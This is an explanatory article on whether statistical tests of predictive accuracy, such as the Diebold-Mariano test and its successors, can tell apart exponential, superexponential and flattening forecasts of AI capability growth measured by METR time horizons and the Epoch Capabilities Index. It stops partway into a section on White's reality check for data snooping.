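# Can tests of predictive ability tell rival forecasts of AI progress apart?

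## Rival forecasts of AI progress and how they are scored

A test of predictive ability is a statistical procedure for comparing forecasts by their errors. When one of two forecasts of the same series has been closer on average, an analyst uses the test to judge whether its advantage is larger than luck would often produce between two equally good forecasts. Econometricians developed the best-known tests in the 1990s and 2000s for series such as inflation and exchange rates, which have long, regular records.

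Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to test. Forecasters disagree widely about how fast AI models (released or tested AI systems) will improve, and only a few dozen measurements could settle the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration and independent validation of its influential forecasting methods. People who compare forecasts with results often have very few results to use. The practical question is whether a lower average error on a handful of releases shows that one forecast is better than another.

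### Two measures of progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. A single benchmark rarely tracks progress for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones soon get nearly everything right. Two research groups have built measures that cover a longer period.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the time horizon: the human working time of tasks that an AI model completes with 50% probability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. They then ran every AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic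 curve to its successes and failures. With natural logarithms, the curve comes to

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half, whatever the value of β. If an AI model has a time horizon of one hour and β is 1, it completes a two-hour task with probability one third and a four-hour task with probability one fifth. The measure concerns the difficulty of tasks. It is not the length of time for which an AI model can work unattended, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

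In a second step, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. The time horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. The slope of the line implies a doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, release dates enter only at this second step, so the method does not build exponential growth into the measurements. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and found a long-run doubling time of 196 days with both the old and new estimates (METR, 2026).

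The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which places AI models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is the logistic function of α(C − D). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted all these values together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, through other models that share benchmarks with each.

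The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them using one older AI benchmark, and the published index uses a rescaled version. In the paper's units, capability rose by about 0.55 a year among frontier releases, meaning AI models that outscored every earlier one when they came out. The index covers many more kinds of task than the time horizon does, but its units have no everyday meaning, so Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's figures. They found that capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (R² of 0.85), with one unit corresponding to a little over five doublings. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

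### Exponential, faster or flattening

A trend curve is a formula fitted to past results and extended forward. METR's is exponential, so the time horizon grows by the same factor over any two periods of equal length. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, supports this shape with data from AI models released between early 2019 and March 2025, which an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling time is less settled than the exponential shape. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI reports that several metrics clearly accelerated at about the time reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared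 in 2024. Someone who believes in exponential growth can read such figures as a single change from one steady rate to a faster one.

Forecasters who hold the superexponential view expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. The best-known proponent is the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. One reason for the view is that AI models do part of the research that produces their successors, so progress speeds up as they improve. A second reason, which doesn't depend on this feedback, is that an AI model better than people at everything should be able to manage tasks of any length. Its time horizon should therefore be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. An objection to this second argument is that METR's measure depends on an absolute success rate, and an AI model can outdo every human and still fail half the time on some very long tasks.

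The group's recent forecasts rest on the feedback argument. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. All of them now expect that AI systems will arrive in 2027 that a company would rather keep than the best human research team. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had earlier given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

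The third claim is that growth will flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose growth speeds up until an inflection point and slows down after it. The analysis treats base capabilities and reasoning capabilities separately. The paper places the inflection point for base capabilities just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and predicts that the one for reasoning capabilities will follow soon, with a plateau after that. The sigmoid has a smaller squared error than METR's exponential, though the paper acknowledges that its curve has more parameters and that the comparison is not rigorous. METR objects that the left half of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different plateaus. For the same reason, a good exponential fit to the left half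 is no evidence that growth will never flatten. No plateau had appeared as of November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe fast progress that is also becoming harder to measure.

Over short periods these curves lie close together, so forecasts that differ completely for 2030 can be nearly the same for the next model release. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months on one curve. A second curve starts at the same rate, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year the second curve is ahead by 0.12 of a doubling, which makes its time horizon less than 10% longer. After three years the gap is 2.7 doublings, a factor of more than six, and after five years the second curve has reached infinity.

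### Dated forecasts, fixed curves and refitted curves

To score a forecast, we need to know what it was and when the forecaster made it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of Cotra's own dated forecasts. On 14 January 2026 the longest time horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, thirty times the gap between the two curves above after a year.

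A forecast like Cotra's can draw on anything the forecaster knows, and it is scored against one outcome per question. Nobody can reconstruct the forecasts the same person would have made in 2022 or 2023. A forecast of when a single event will happen, such as the one by Lifland and colleagues, can only ever be scored against one outcome.

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a time horizon of one working month, which it reaches between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A line fitted only once predicts every later release without further work, but its lead time, meaning how far ahead the forecast is made, lengthens with each release, so an error in the slope makes the forecast steadily less accurate. If the true doubling time since the fit were 135 days and the line assumed 207, the line would be 0.9 of a doubling too low after one year and 1.9 too low after two, and its squared error would quadruple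 between those dates.

A forecaster can also refit the curve whenever a new result arrives and use it only to predict the next one. This yields many forecasts, with lead times of only weeks or months. Their record is evidence about the procedure (fit an exponential to everything so far, then extend it) more than about any particular curve. Each forecast must use only what was known on its date, including the measurements as they then stood, because METR revises its figures. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its analysis had lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Scoring a forecast based on the earlier figures against the corrected ones would penalize the forecaster for METR's mistake.

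None of this applies to a curve scored on the same results it was fitted to. That score measures fit, and extra parameters can improve the fit of a curve that forecasts badly. The sigmoid's smaller squared error is a score of this kind.

People who score forecasts informally often ignore dates. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, a reader replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called the result strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, whereas the curve on the reader's graph reached four hours at the end of December. The reader judged that no bigger release would come that year, so the conclusion depended on a further forecast as well as the measurement.

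### Losses and the choice of scale

A loss is a penalty for a forecast's error. It is usually the squared error, which penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. The loss difference is the loss of one forecast minus the loss of another on the same outcome, so a negative number means that the first forecast did better. The invented example below compares two forecasts of the time horizons of three releases, with losses in squared doublings. An error of one doubling means that the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of two.

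| Release | Measured (minutes) | Forecast A (minutes) | Forecast B (minutes) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss difference, A minus B | Loss difference in squared minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −3,600 |
| Second | 120 | 120 | 240 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −14,400 |
| Third | 480 | 240 | 480 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +57,600 |
| Average | | | | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | +13,200 |

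Both columns score the same forecasts against the same outcomes. Forecast A has half the average loss of B when error is measured in doublings, but B clearly wins when it is measured in minutes, because the third release has the longest time horizon and its error is much larger than the other two.

Scoring in minutes also favours those who expect a plateau, because it penalises forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low by the same factor. If A's forecast for the third release had been 960 minutes instead of 240, it would still have been off by one doubling, but its loss in squared minutes would have been four times as large.

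The scale also affects which number a forecaster should report. The average of a forecaster's probability distribution minimises the expected squared error, and that average depends on whether time is measured in minutes or doublings. Cotra's percentiles are nearly symmetrical in ratio, since 24 hours is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is about 1.7 times 24. If the distribution is symmetrical in doublings, 24 hours is the best single forecast on that scale. If the error is measured in squared minutes, the best forecast is about 28 hours (assuming a lognormal distribution), because the long upper tail raises the average.

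Doublings are the more natural unit for a quantity that has grown by a factor of thousands, and they make METR's scale roughly proportional to Epoch's, where an error of 0.1 in the paper's units is about half a doubling. But doublings are not neutral either, because the same number of doublings can represent different gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the successes of 26 AI models and found that it hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An error of one doubling is a smaller error in capability when time horizons are ten minutes than when they are three hours, but the squared error in doublings is the same. Since every scale involves such choices, an analyst should choose the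 loss function before seeing which forecast scores best on it.

### From an average loss to a conclusion

Forecast A had the lower loss in doublings over three releases. It is the better forecast if it also has the lower expected loss, which is the average loss it would have if the contest continued under the same conditions. A statistical test uses the observed losses to judge whether the expected losses differ. The analyst starts by assuming a null hypothesis, here that the expected loss difference is zero, and rejects it if the observed average difference is further from zero than chance would easily produce.

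The size of such a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, and it should equal the level the analyst has stated, usually 5%. If the stated level is 5% but the real size is 20%, the test will find a difference in one out of five comparisons between equally accurate forecasts. Power is how often the test rejects a false null hypothesis, so a test with low power misses most real differences in accuracy.

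A test that counts how often each forecast is closer has little power when there are few releases. Suppose two forecasts are equally good, each has an even chance of being closer on any release, and the releases are independent. With five releases, one of the two will win them all 6.25% of the time, so even a clean sweep is not significant at the 5% level. With six releases the figure is 3.1%, so a clean sweep, and only a clean sweep, rejects equal accuracy. But a much better forecast, with an 80% chance of being closer each time, would win all six only 26% of the time, so the test would miss this large difference in accuracy in about three contests out of four.

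That calculation assumed independent releases, but successive loss differences are usually correlated. If growth speeds up for a year, a forecast that was too low in spring will probably be too low in summer and autumn as well, so the three results provide less evidence against it than three independent ones would. Measurement adds to the correlation because, as Kwa and colleagues note, a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises the estimates for all AI models together. The long-run variance, which is the variance of a scaled average, accounts for this by adding the covariances between loss differences at different dates to the variance of a single loss difference. If neighbouring loss differences have a correlation of 0.5 and more distant ones have none, the long-run variance is about twice the ordinary variance, and twenty results estimate the average about as precisely as ten independent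 ones. An analyst who ignores the correlation will reject the null hypothesis too often.

Most versions of the standard tests also require the loss difference to be stationary, meaning that its average, its spread, and the dependence between one result and the next do not change over time. Otherwise there is no single expected loss difference to test. Two curves fitted once in 2025, one exponential and one superexponential, are unlikely to meet this condition, because they start almost together and then separate at a growing rate. Their early loss differences will be close to zero and their late ones very large, so the average will depend mostly on when the analyst ends the comparison.

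## Testing two forecasts for equal accuracy

The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, is the standard way to test whether two forecasts have the same expected loss. It is a t-test on the average loss difference, with a standard error that allows for correlation between successive loss differences. The calculation is short, but it is harder to decide what "equally accurate" should mean when the forecasts come from curves with estimated parameters.

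### The Diebold-Mariano statistic

Suppose that two forecasters have predicted the same n outcomes, and write e₁ₜ and e₂ₜ for their errors on outcome t. With a loss function L, the loss difference is

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

The null hypothesis is that dₜ has an expected value of zero. To test it, the analyst needs the standard error of d̄, the average of the n observed loss differences. For an average of correlated numbers, the variance is

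Var(d̄) = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) γₖ], summing over k from 1 to n − 1

Here γ₀ is the variance of a single loss difference and γₖ is the covariance between loss differences that are k places apart. The factor (1 − k/n) is there because n results contain only n − k pairs at that distance. If the covariances die out quickly, the expression in square brackets approaches the long-run variance as n grows:

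σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

The standard error of d̄ is therefore about σ/√n. The analyst replaces σ² with an estimate and divides:

DM = d̄ / √(σ̂²/n)

The average of many weakly dependent numbers is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, even if the numbers are not. So when the null hypothesis is true and n is large, DM approximately follows the standard normal distribution, and the test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level if DM is beyond ±1.96.

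Suppose that forecast A's average loss over 40 outcomes is 0.35 squared doublings lower than forecast B's. The loss differences have a variance of 1, neighbouring ones have a covariance of 0.4, and more distant ones are uncorrelated. An analyst who ignored the covariance would calculate a standard error of √(1/40), or 0.158, and a statistic of −2.21, which is significant. But the long-run variance is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, so the correct standard error is 0.212 and the statistic is −1.65, which is not significant.

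As Coroneo and Iacone (2020) point out in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, the test allows forecast errors that are non-normal or correlated over time. It also allows the two forecasters' errors to be correlated with each other, which they usually are, because both forecasters face the same surprises. Either forecast can be biased, since a forecaster who is always half a doubling too low just has a higher loss. The outcome can also have a trend. For example, a time horizon can grow a thousandfold without causing difficulty if the errors, measured in doublings, stay about the same size.

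The loss difference must have a stable mean, and the dependence between results must fade as they get further apart. Coroneo and Iacone let the spread of the loss difference change over time, but they require that extreme values are not too common and that the variance of √n × d̄ stays above zero. This last requirement fails for nested curves. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that an unstable mean inflates the estimated long-run variance so much that the size of the test falls to zero in large samples.

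### Forecasts with long lead times

Loss differences are almost certain to be correlated when forecasters look more than one period ahead. Suppose somebody measures the time horizon every month, and its base-2 logarithm rises each month by a known amount plus an unpredictable shock. The error of the best three-month-ahead forecast is the sum of three monthly shocks. The error for June is the sum of the shocks in April, May and June, and the error for July is the sum of those in May, June and July. These errors share two of their three shocks, so their correlation is two thirds. The June and August errors share one shock, and the June and September errors share none.

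The same reasoning applies to any lead time. If forecasts made h periods ahead are optimal, errors that are h or more periods apart are uncorrelated. Diebold and Mariano therefore estimated the long-run variance from the variance and the first h − 1 covariances:

σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁)

For forecasts one month ahead, this is the ordinary variance, while for forecasts a year ahead it includes eleven covariances. Economists still use this version. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies it to forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation up to twelve months ahead, and justifies the covariance terms by noting that the forecasts overlap.

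The estimated long-run variance can be negative, because the formula gives every covariance full weight however imprecise it is. Six loss differences that alternate between 1.2 and −0.8 have an average of 0.2, a variance of 1 and a covariance between neighbours of −5/6. For h = 2 the estimate is 1 − 10/6, or −2/3, which has no real square root, so the test statistic cannot be calculated. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens frequently when lead times are long and samples are small. If h equals the number of outcomes, the formula adds up all the sample covariances, and their total is always zero. An analyst therefore cannot use it to test year-ahead forecasts on twelve monthly results. Giving less weight to the more distant covariances can prevent negative estimates, but it does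 not reliably stop the test from rejecting too often in short series.

The rule of h − 1 covariances is right only for optimal forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone (2021), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, list other sources of correlation, such as a forecast that is suboptimal under squared error or one that is optimal under a different loss function. They also show that the test loses power as the dependence gets stronger. For AI progress, suboptimal forecasts are the more likely problem. If someone refits an exponential after every release to predict only the next one, h = 1 and the rule includes no covariances, but the errors will still be correlated if growth has sped up.

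### Forecasts, curves and methods

Diebold and Mariano's null hypothesis concerns the forecasts as issued, whether they came from an equation, a survey or a hunch. Coroneo and Iacone, for instance, tested economists' survey forecasts of American growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates against a random walk. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, complains that much of the later literature instead uses the test to compare the equations behind the forecasts. For that purpose, Diebold recommends simpler methods that use the full sample.

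An economist can also use these tests to compare two curves, by fitting both to the early part of a series, forecasting the rest, and treating the errors as evidence about the curves. The economist may fit each curve once, refit it to all the data so far (an expanding window), or refit it to a fixed number of recent observations (a rolling window). In each case the errors come partly from the shape of the curve and partly from imprecise parameter estimates, so the economist has to specify whether the null hypothesis of equal accuracy includes estimation error.

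West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, leaves it out. The null hypothesis is that the two curves would have the same expected loss at their population parameters, meaning the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. Since the analyst has only the estimates, the standard error may need a correction. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, set out West's formula for the long-run variance, which has the form

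Ω = V + λ₁C + λ₂E

V is what the long-run variance would be if the parameters were known. E comes from errors in the parameter estimates, and C from the covariance between those errors and the losses. The weights depend on whether and how the economist refits the curves, and on the ratio of the number of forecasts to the number of observations in the first fit. When the two numbers are equal, λ₂ is 1 for curves fitted once, 0.67 for a rolling window and 0.61 for an expanding one. Refitting reduces the weight because the same estimation error no longer affects every forecast.

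C and E can often be ignored. Both are negligible if there are few forecasts compared with the observations in the first fit. Both are zero if the analyst fits the curves by minimizing the same loss that scores the forecasts, because the population parameters then minimize the expected loss, and a small error in a parameter near that minimum makes almost no difference. An exponential fitted by least squares in doublings and scored by squared error in doublings meets this condition. If the analyst scores the same curve by squared error in minutes, the condition fails and the ordinary Diebold-Mariano standard error can be wrong.

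A forecaster, however, has to live with estimation error. Consider two curves for the time horizon H at release t:

straight line: log₂H = a + bt

quadratic: log₂H = a + bt + ct²

The line represents exponential growth, and the quadratic allows growth to speed up or slow down. Suppose an analyst fits both by least squares to 20 equally spaced releases with independent noise, then forecasts the first and fifth releases after the sample. The table shows the expected squared errors as multiples of the noise variance. These errors depend on how large the true curvature c is compared with the standard error of its estimate.

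| True curvature | Line, next release | Quadratic, next release | Line, fifth release | Quadratic, fifth release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.22 | 1.55 | 1.37 | 3.15 |
| One standard error | 1.55 | 1.55 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Two standard errors | 2.57 | 1.55 | 8.50 | 3.15 |

If growth is exactly exponential, the line and the quadratic are equally accurate in West's sense, because with unlimited data both would recover the true line. In practice the quadratic forecasts worse, because estimating a parameter that should be zero adds 28% to its expected squared error for the next release and more than doubles it for the fifth. The two are equally accurate in practice when the true curvature is one standard error, since the bias of the line then exactly offsets the extra noise of the quadratic. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling and releases come every two months, this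 means the line forecasts as well as the quadratic even though growth is not exponential and the doubling time falls from seven months to 4.7 over the sample.

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, count estimation error as part of the forecast. They compare forecasting methods, each made up of a curve, an estimation procedure and a choice of data. When a large, correct equation is compared with a small, wrong one, West's test will tend to favour the large one, while Giacomini and White's may favour the small one if the estimates are imprecise. For the average loss difference, their statistic is the same as Diebold and Mariano's, but it tests a different hypothesis, so a rejection means something different.

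Their theory needs a window with a maximum length, such as a rolling window, because the expected loss difference changes as an expanding window accumulates data. In the example of the line and the quadratic, the standard error of the curvature is less than a fifth as large with 40 releases as with 20. Curvature that made the two methods equally accurate at 20 releases is therefore more than five standard errors at 40, and the quadratic is clearly better. Estimation error eventually disappears under an expanding window, while a rolling window keeps it roughly constant.

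Giacomini and White also propose a stricter null hypothesis, under which the expected loss difference is zero given everything known when the forecasts were made. If it holds, nobody could have predicted which forecast would do better. To test it, an analyst can regress the loss difference on things known in advance, such as the previous loss difference, and reject the null if they predict it. In AI forecasting, the test could show that a superexponential curve does better after a run of fast releases even though it does no better on average.

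This stricter hypothesis is hardly ever true. With squared errors, the loss difference between forecasts f₁ and f₂ of an outcome y is

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂)

The expected difference between two forecasts' squared errors is zero only if the forecasts coincide or the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them, as Giacomini and White (2003) noted in their working paper *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. The hypothesis of equal accuracy requires this at every date. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the hypothesis cannot hold under a rolling window. McCracken (2020), in a paper also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs a case in which it does hold, partly to show how unlikely that is.

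The hypothesis about average accuracy is more plausible, but its test has problems too. Zhu and Timmermann found that Giacomini and White's approach can reject a true null hypothesis at a rate far from the stated level. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives an example in which the null hypothesis is true but the statistic grows without limit, so the test is certain to reject in a large enough sample. This contradicts claims by Diebold and by Giacomini and White that the statistic approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. One counterexample doesn't show that the problem is common, but it means that an analyst cannot rely on the normal distribution merely because the window is short or the forecasts were taken as given.

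### Nested curves

The straight line is nested in the quadratic, because setting c to zero turns the quadratic into the line. This makes the usual test break down under West's null hypothesis. If c is zero, the two curves have the same population parameters and produce the same forecasts, so their loss difference is zero for every release and has zero variance. With known parameters, the Diebold-Mariano statistic would be zero divided by zero.

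In a real sample the estimate of c is not exactly zero, so an analyst can always calculate the statistic and may not notice anything wrong. But the forecasts differ only because of estimation error. As the sample grows, the average loss difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and the distribution of their ratio depends on how the estimation errors build up from one refit to the next. Clark and McCracken derived this distribution for linear equations. It involves integrals of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and depends on the number of extra parameters and on how the analyst divides the data between fitting and forecasting.

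The distribution also has a different centre. In the first row of the table, the loss of the line minus the loss of the quadratic has an expected value of −0.34 for the next release, even though the curves are equal in population. Since evidence of curvature would be a positive difference, the normal critical values are too high, and the test will often miss real curvature.

One remedy is to remove the handicap. Clark and McCracken describe an adjustment, due to Todd Clark and Kenneth West, which subtracts the squared gap between the two forecasts from the squared error of the larger curve:

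adjusted difference = (y − f₁)² − [(y − f₂)² − (f₁ − f₂)²]

In the example, the expected squared gap is 0.34 when c is zero, so the adjustment offsets the handicap exactly. For linear equations, the normal critical values are then approximately right for a one-sided test in many cases. The adjustment can reverse the apparent result. Suppose the line has an average squared error of 1.2, the quadratic has 1.3, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.6. The line forecast better, but the adjusted difference is 1.2 − (1.3 − 0.6) = +0.5, which counts in favour of the quadratic. These results are consistent because the adjusted test concerns whether c is zero. It would therefore be a mistake to use the test result to choose a curve for forecasting the next release.

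In *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) see some value in the handicap because it protects against overfitting. They simulated 50 observations in which the predictors had no real relationship to the outcome, then searched through equations with four predictors. When they scored equations on the data used to fit them, a single equation had a 5% chance of beating the true model by a certain margin. On new data, they had to search through 4,845 equations for the same chance of finding one that did. They warn that compensating larger equations for their complexity weakens this protection. The protection is useful for AI forecasts because researchers can choose among many superexponential and S-shaped formulas after looking at the data.

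The theory behind Clark and McCracken's critical values assumes stationary predictors, but trend curves use time and its square, which grow without limit. An analyst comparing the line with the quadratic should therefore simulate the critical values, using a procedure similar to the bootstraps that Clark and McCracken describe. The analyst fits the line, adds random noise to it to create an artificial series, refits both curves at each forecast date and records the test statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the 95th percentile of the recorded statistics is the critical value for a 5% test. This value is only as reliable as the simulated noise, which should have the same correlation over time as the real noise.

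Comparing forecasts is an indirect way to find out whether c is zero. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, also by Hansen and Timmermann, links forecast comparisons of nested equations to the ordinary test of whether the extra parameters are zero. Running that test on all the data is simpler and has more power, which supports Diebold's advice. But its power can still be low. With curvature of one standard error, which in the example can mean a large fall in the doubling time, a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject c = 0 only about 17% of the time.

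### Overlapping curves

The same breakdown can occur when neither curve is a special case of the other. For example, a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before becomes an exponential if that percentage is zero, and an S-shaped curve becomes one if its plateau is infinitely high. So if growth is exponential, the two curves have the same population forecasts, even though they express opposite views of the future, and the variance of their loss difference is again zero.

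Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) study this problem in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*. In their terms, two equations overlap when they use different sets of predictors but only the shared predictors, or none, have predictive power. Formally, overlap means that the long-run variance of the loss difference tends to zero under the null hypothesis. Nested equations are one example.

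The right critical values depend on whether the curves overlap, and an analyst may not be able to tell this from the data. If the curves don't overlap, the Diebold-Mariano statistic has its normal limit, although the test tends to reject too often in moderate samples. If they do, the statistic can have a limit like the one for nested curves, or it can shrink to zero. It shrinks to zero when the analyst estimates the long-run variance with more and more covariances as the sample grows, because the average loss difference then falls faster than its estimated standard error. In that case, the test will almost never reject. An earlier solution was to test for overlap first and choose the critical values accordingly.

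Corradi and colleagues avoid the preliminary test by adding random noise to the statistic. They draw a standard normal number eₜ for each of the P forecasts and calculate

[(1/√P) Σdₜ + η(1/√P) Σeₜ] / √(σ̂² + η²(1/P) Σeₜ²)

where η is a small positive number that shrinks as the sample grows. If the loss difference has a positive long-run variance, the noise becomes negligible and the result is the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic. If the variance collapses, the noise dominates both the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio is still approximately standard normal. The analyst can use the usual critical value of 1.96 in both cases. Corradi and colleagues prove that the size approaches the stated level whether the curves overlap completely, partly or not at all. In their simulations the modified test stayed close to that level, whereas the ordinary test rejected too rarely for overlapping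 equations and too often for the others.

When the curves overlap, however, the outcome depends on the random numbers. If many researchers ran the test at the 5% level on the same data, about one in twenty would reject. A researcher can guard against this by repeating the test with several independent sets of random numbers and rejecting only if every repetition does. With three sets, the chance of a false rejection for fully overlapping curves falls to about one in 8,000. But this makes the test very conservative and less able to detect small differences.

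A few dozen AI results are too few for the noise to become negligible. Corradi and colleagues choose η by weighing the power lost to the noise against the error in size without it. The value they obtain shrinks so slowly that, ignoring logarithmic terms, halving it takes about 64 times as much data. Their proofs also assume a stationary series, so an analyst would at least have to remove the trend first. Their own application, forecasting returns on American government bonds, uses much longer and steadier data than any record of AI progress.

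### The right null hypothesis for AI forecasts

Diebold and Mariano's original null hypothesis is the right one for dated, published forecasts. The numbers are fixed, so the analyst can score them without knowing how Cotra arrived at a median of 24 hours or what uncertainty the AI Futures Project attached to the parameters of its curve. But the test needs a series of outcomes, which a single year-end forecast does not provide.

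This null hypothesis is also appropriate for the line that Kwa and colleagues fitted in 2025, when the analyst scores that line on later releases. Rejecting it would be evidence against that particular line but not against exponential growth in general, because another exponential with a shorter doubling time might forecast very well.

Nesting, where one formula is a special case of the other, does not break the test for published curves. Their parameters are already fixed, so the curves give different numbers and the loss difference is not identically zero. But the difference can be too small for the test to be useful. Suppose the lower of two curves is correct and the measurements have a standard error of one doubling, roughly what METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies. If the curves are 0.12 of a doubling apart, as the steady and accelerating curves are after one year,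 the expected loss difference is 0.0144 squared doublings in size, with a standard deviation of 0.24. It would take more than 1,000 independent results for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero. If the curves are 2.7 doublings apart, as those two are after three years, a few results would be enough.

For curves that a forecaster refits after every release, Giacomini and White's null hypothesis about average accuracy is the better choice, because the practical aim is to learn which procedure will forecast the next release more accurately, including any error from estimating extra parameters on a short record. Their theory does not cover the common practice of fitting all the results since 2019, because that window keeps expanding. An analyst could instead fit only the latest 12 frontier releases, but the theory also requires many more forecasts than there are observations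 in the window. A record of 36 releases would provide 24 forecasts, only twice the length of the window, and Clark and McCracken note that there is little evidence on how large this ratio has to be.

West's null hypothesis fits the scientific question of whether growth is exponential, which is separate from how best to forecast it. But testing the curvature directly, using every measurement, is a better way to answer that question. Even if the test finds that growth is speeding up, the straight line may still be the safer way to forecast the next release when the record is too short to estimate the acceleration well.

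## Testing whether any of many forecasts beats a reference

The Diebold-Mariano test works for two forecasts that the analyst picked before seeing the results. But analysts often try several trend curves and test the one that did best. Part of that curve's lead over the reference forecast (the forecast the others have to beat) is then due to the selection, so the usual critical value is too low. Econometricians have developed tests that correct for this selection.

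### Data snooping

Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose a forecasting method or draw conclusions about it. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares it to a newsletter scam. A swindler sends a free stock market newsletter to 1,024 people, telling half that the market will rise next week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, the swindler writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row and may well pay for the eleventh.

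The same thing can happen by accident. If an analyst runs eight independent tests at the 5% level and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The number of comparisons grows quickly because the analyst also chooses where the data start and how to score errors. Four trend curves, three starting dates and two loss functions make 24 comparisons, and 24 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 71% of the time.

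Comparisons of trend curves are not independent, because the analyst scores them all on the same results and many of the curves are similar. Eight identical curves would give a false alarm only 5% of the time, and eight similar ones between 5% and 34% of the time. With the Bonferroni correction, the analyst tests each of the eight at 5%/8, or 0.625%. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the curves are related, but it is much too strict when they are similar.

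Researchers who study a single history can hardly avoid data snooping. Anyone who proposes a new curve for AI progress in 2026 has already seen the results that earlier curves got wrong. White therefore aimed to measure the effect of the search, so that researchers could keep searching and still draw valid conclusions.

### White's reality check

Suppose there are m rivals to the reference forecast and n outcomes. For rival k, write the loss difference on outcome t as

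dₖₜ = loss of the reference − loss of rival k

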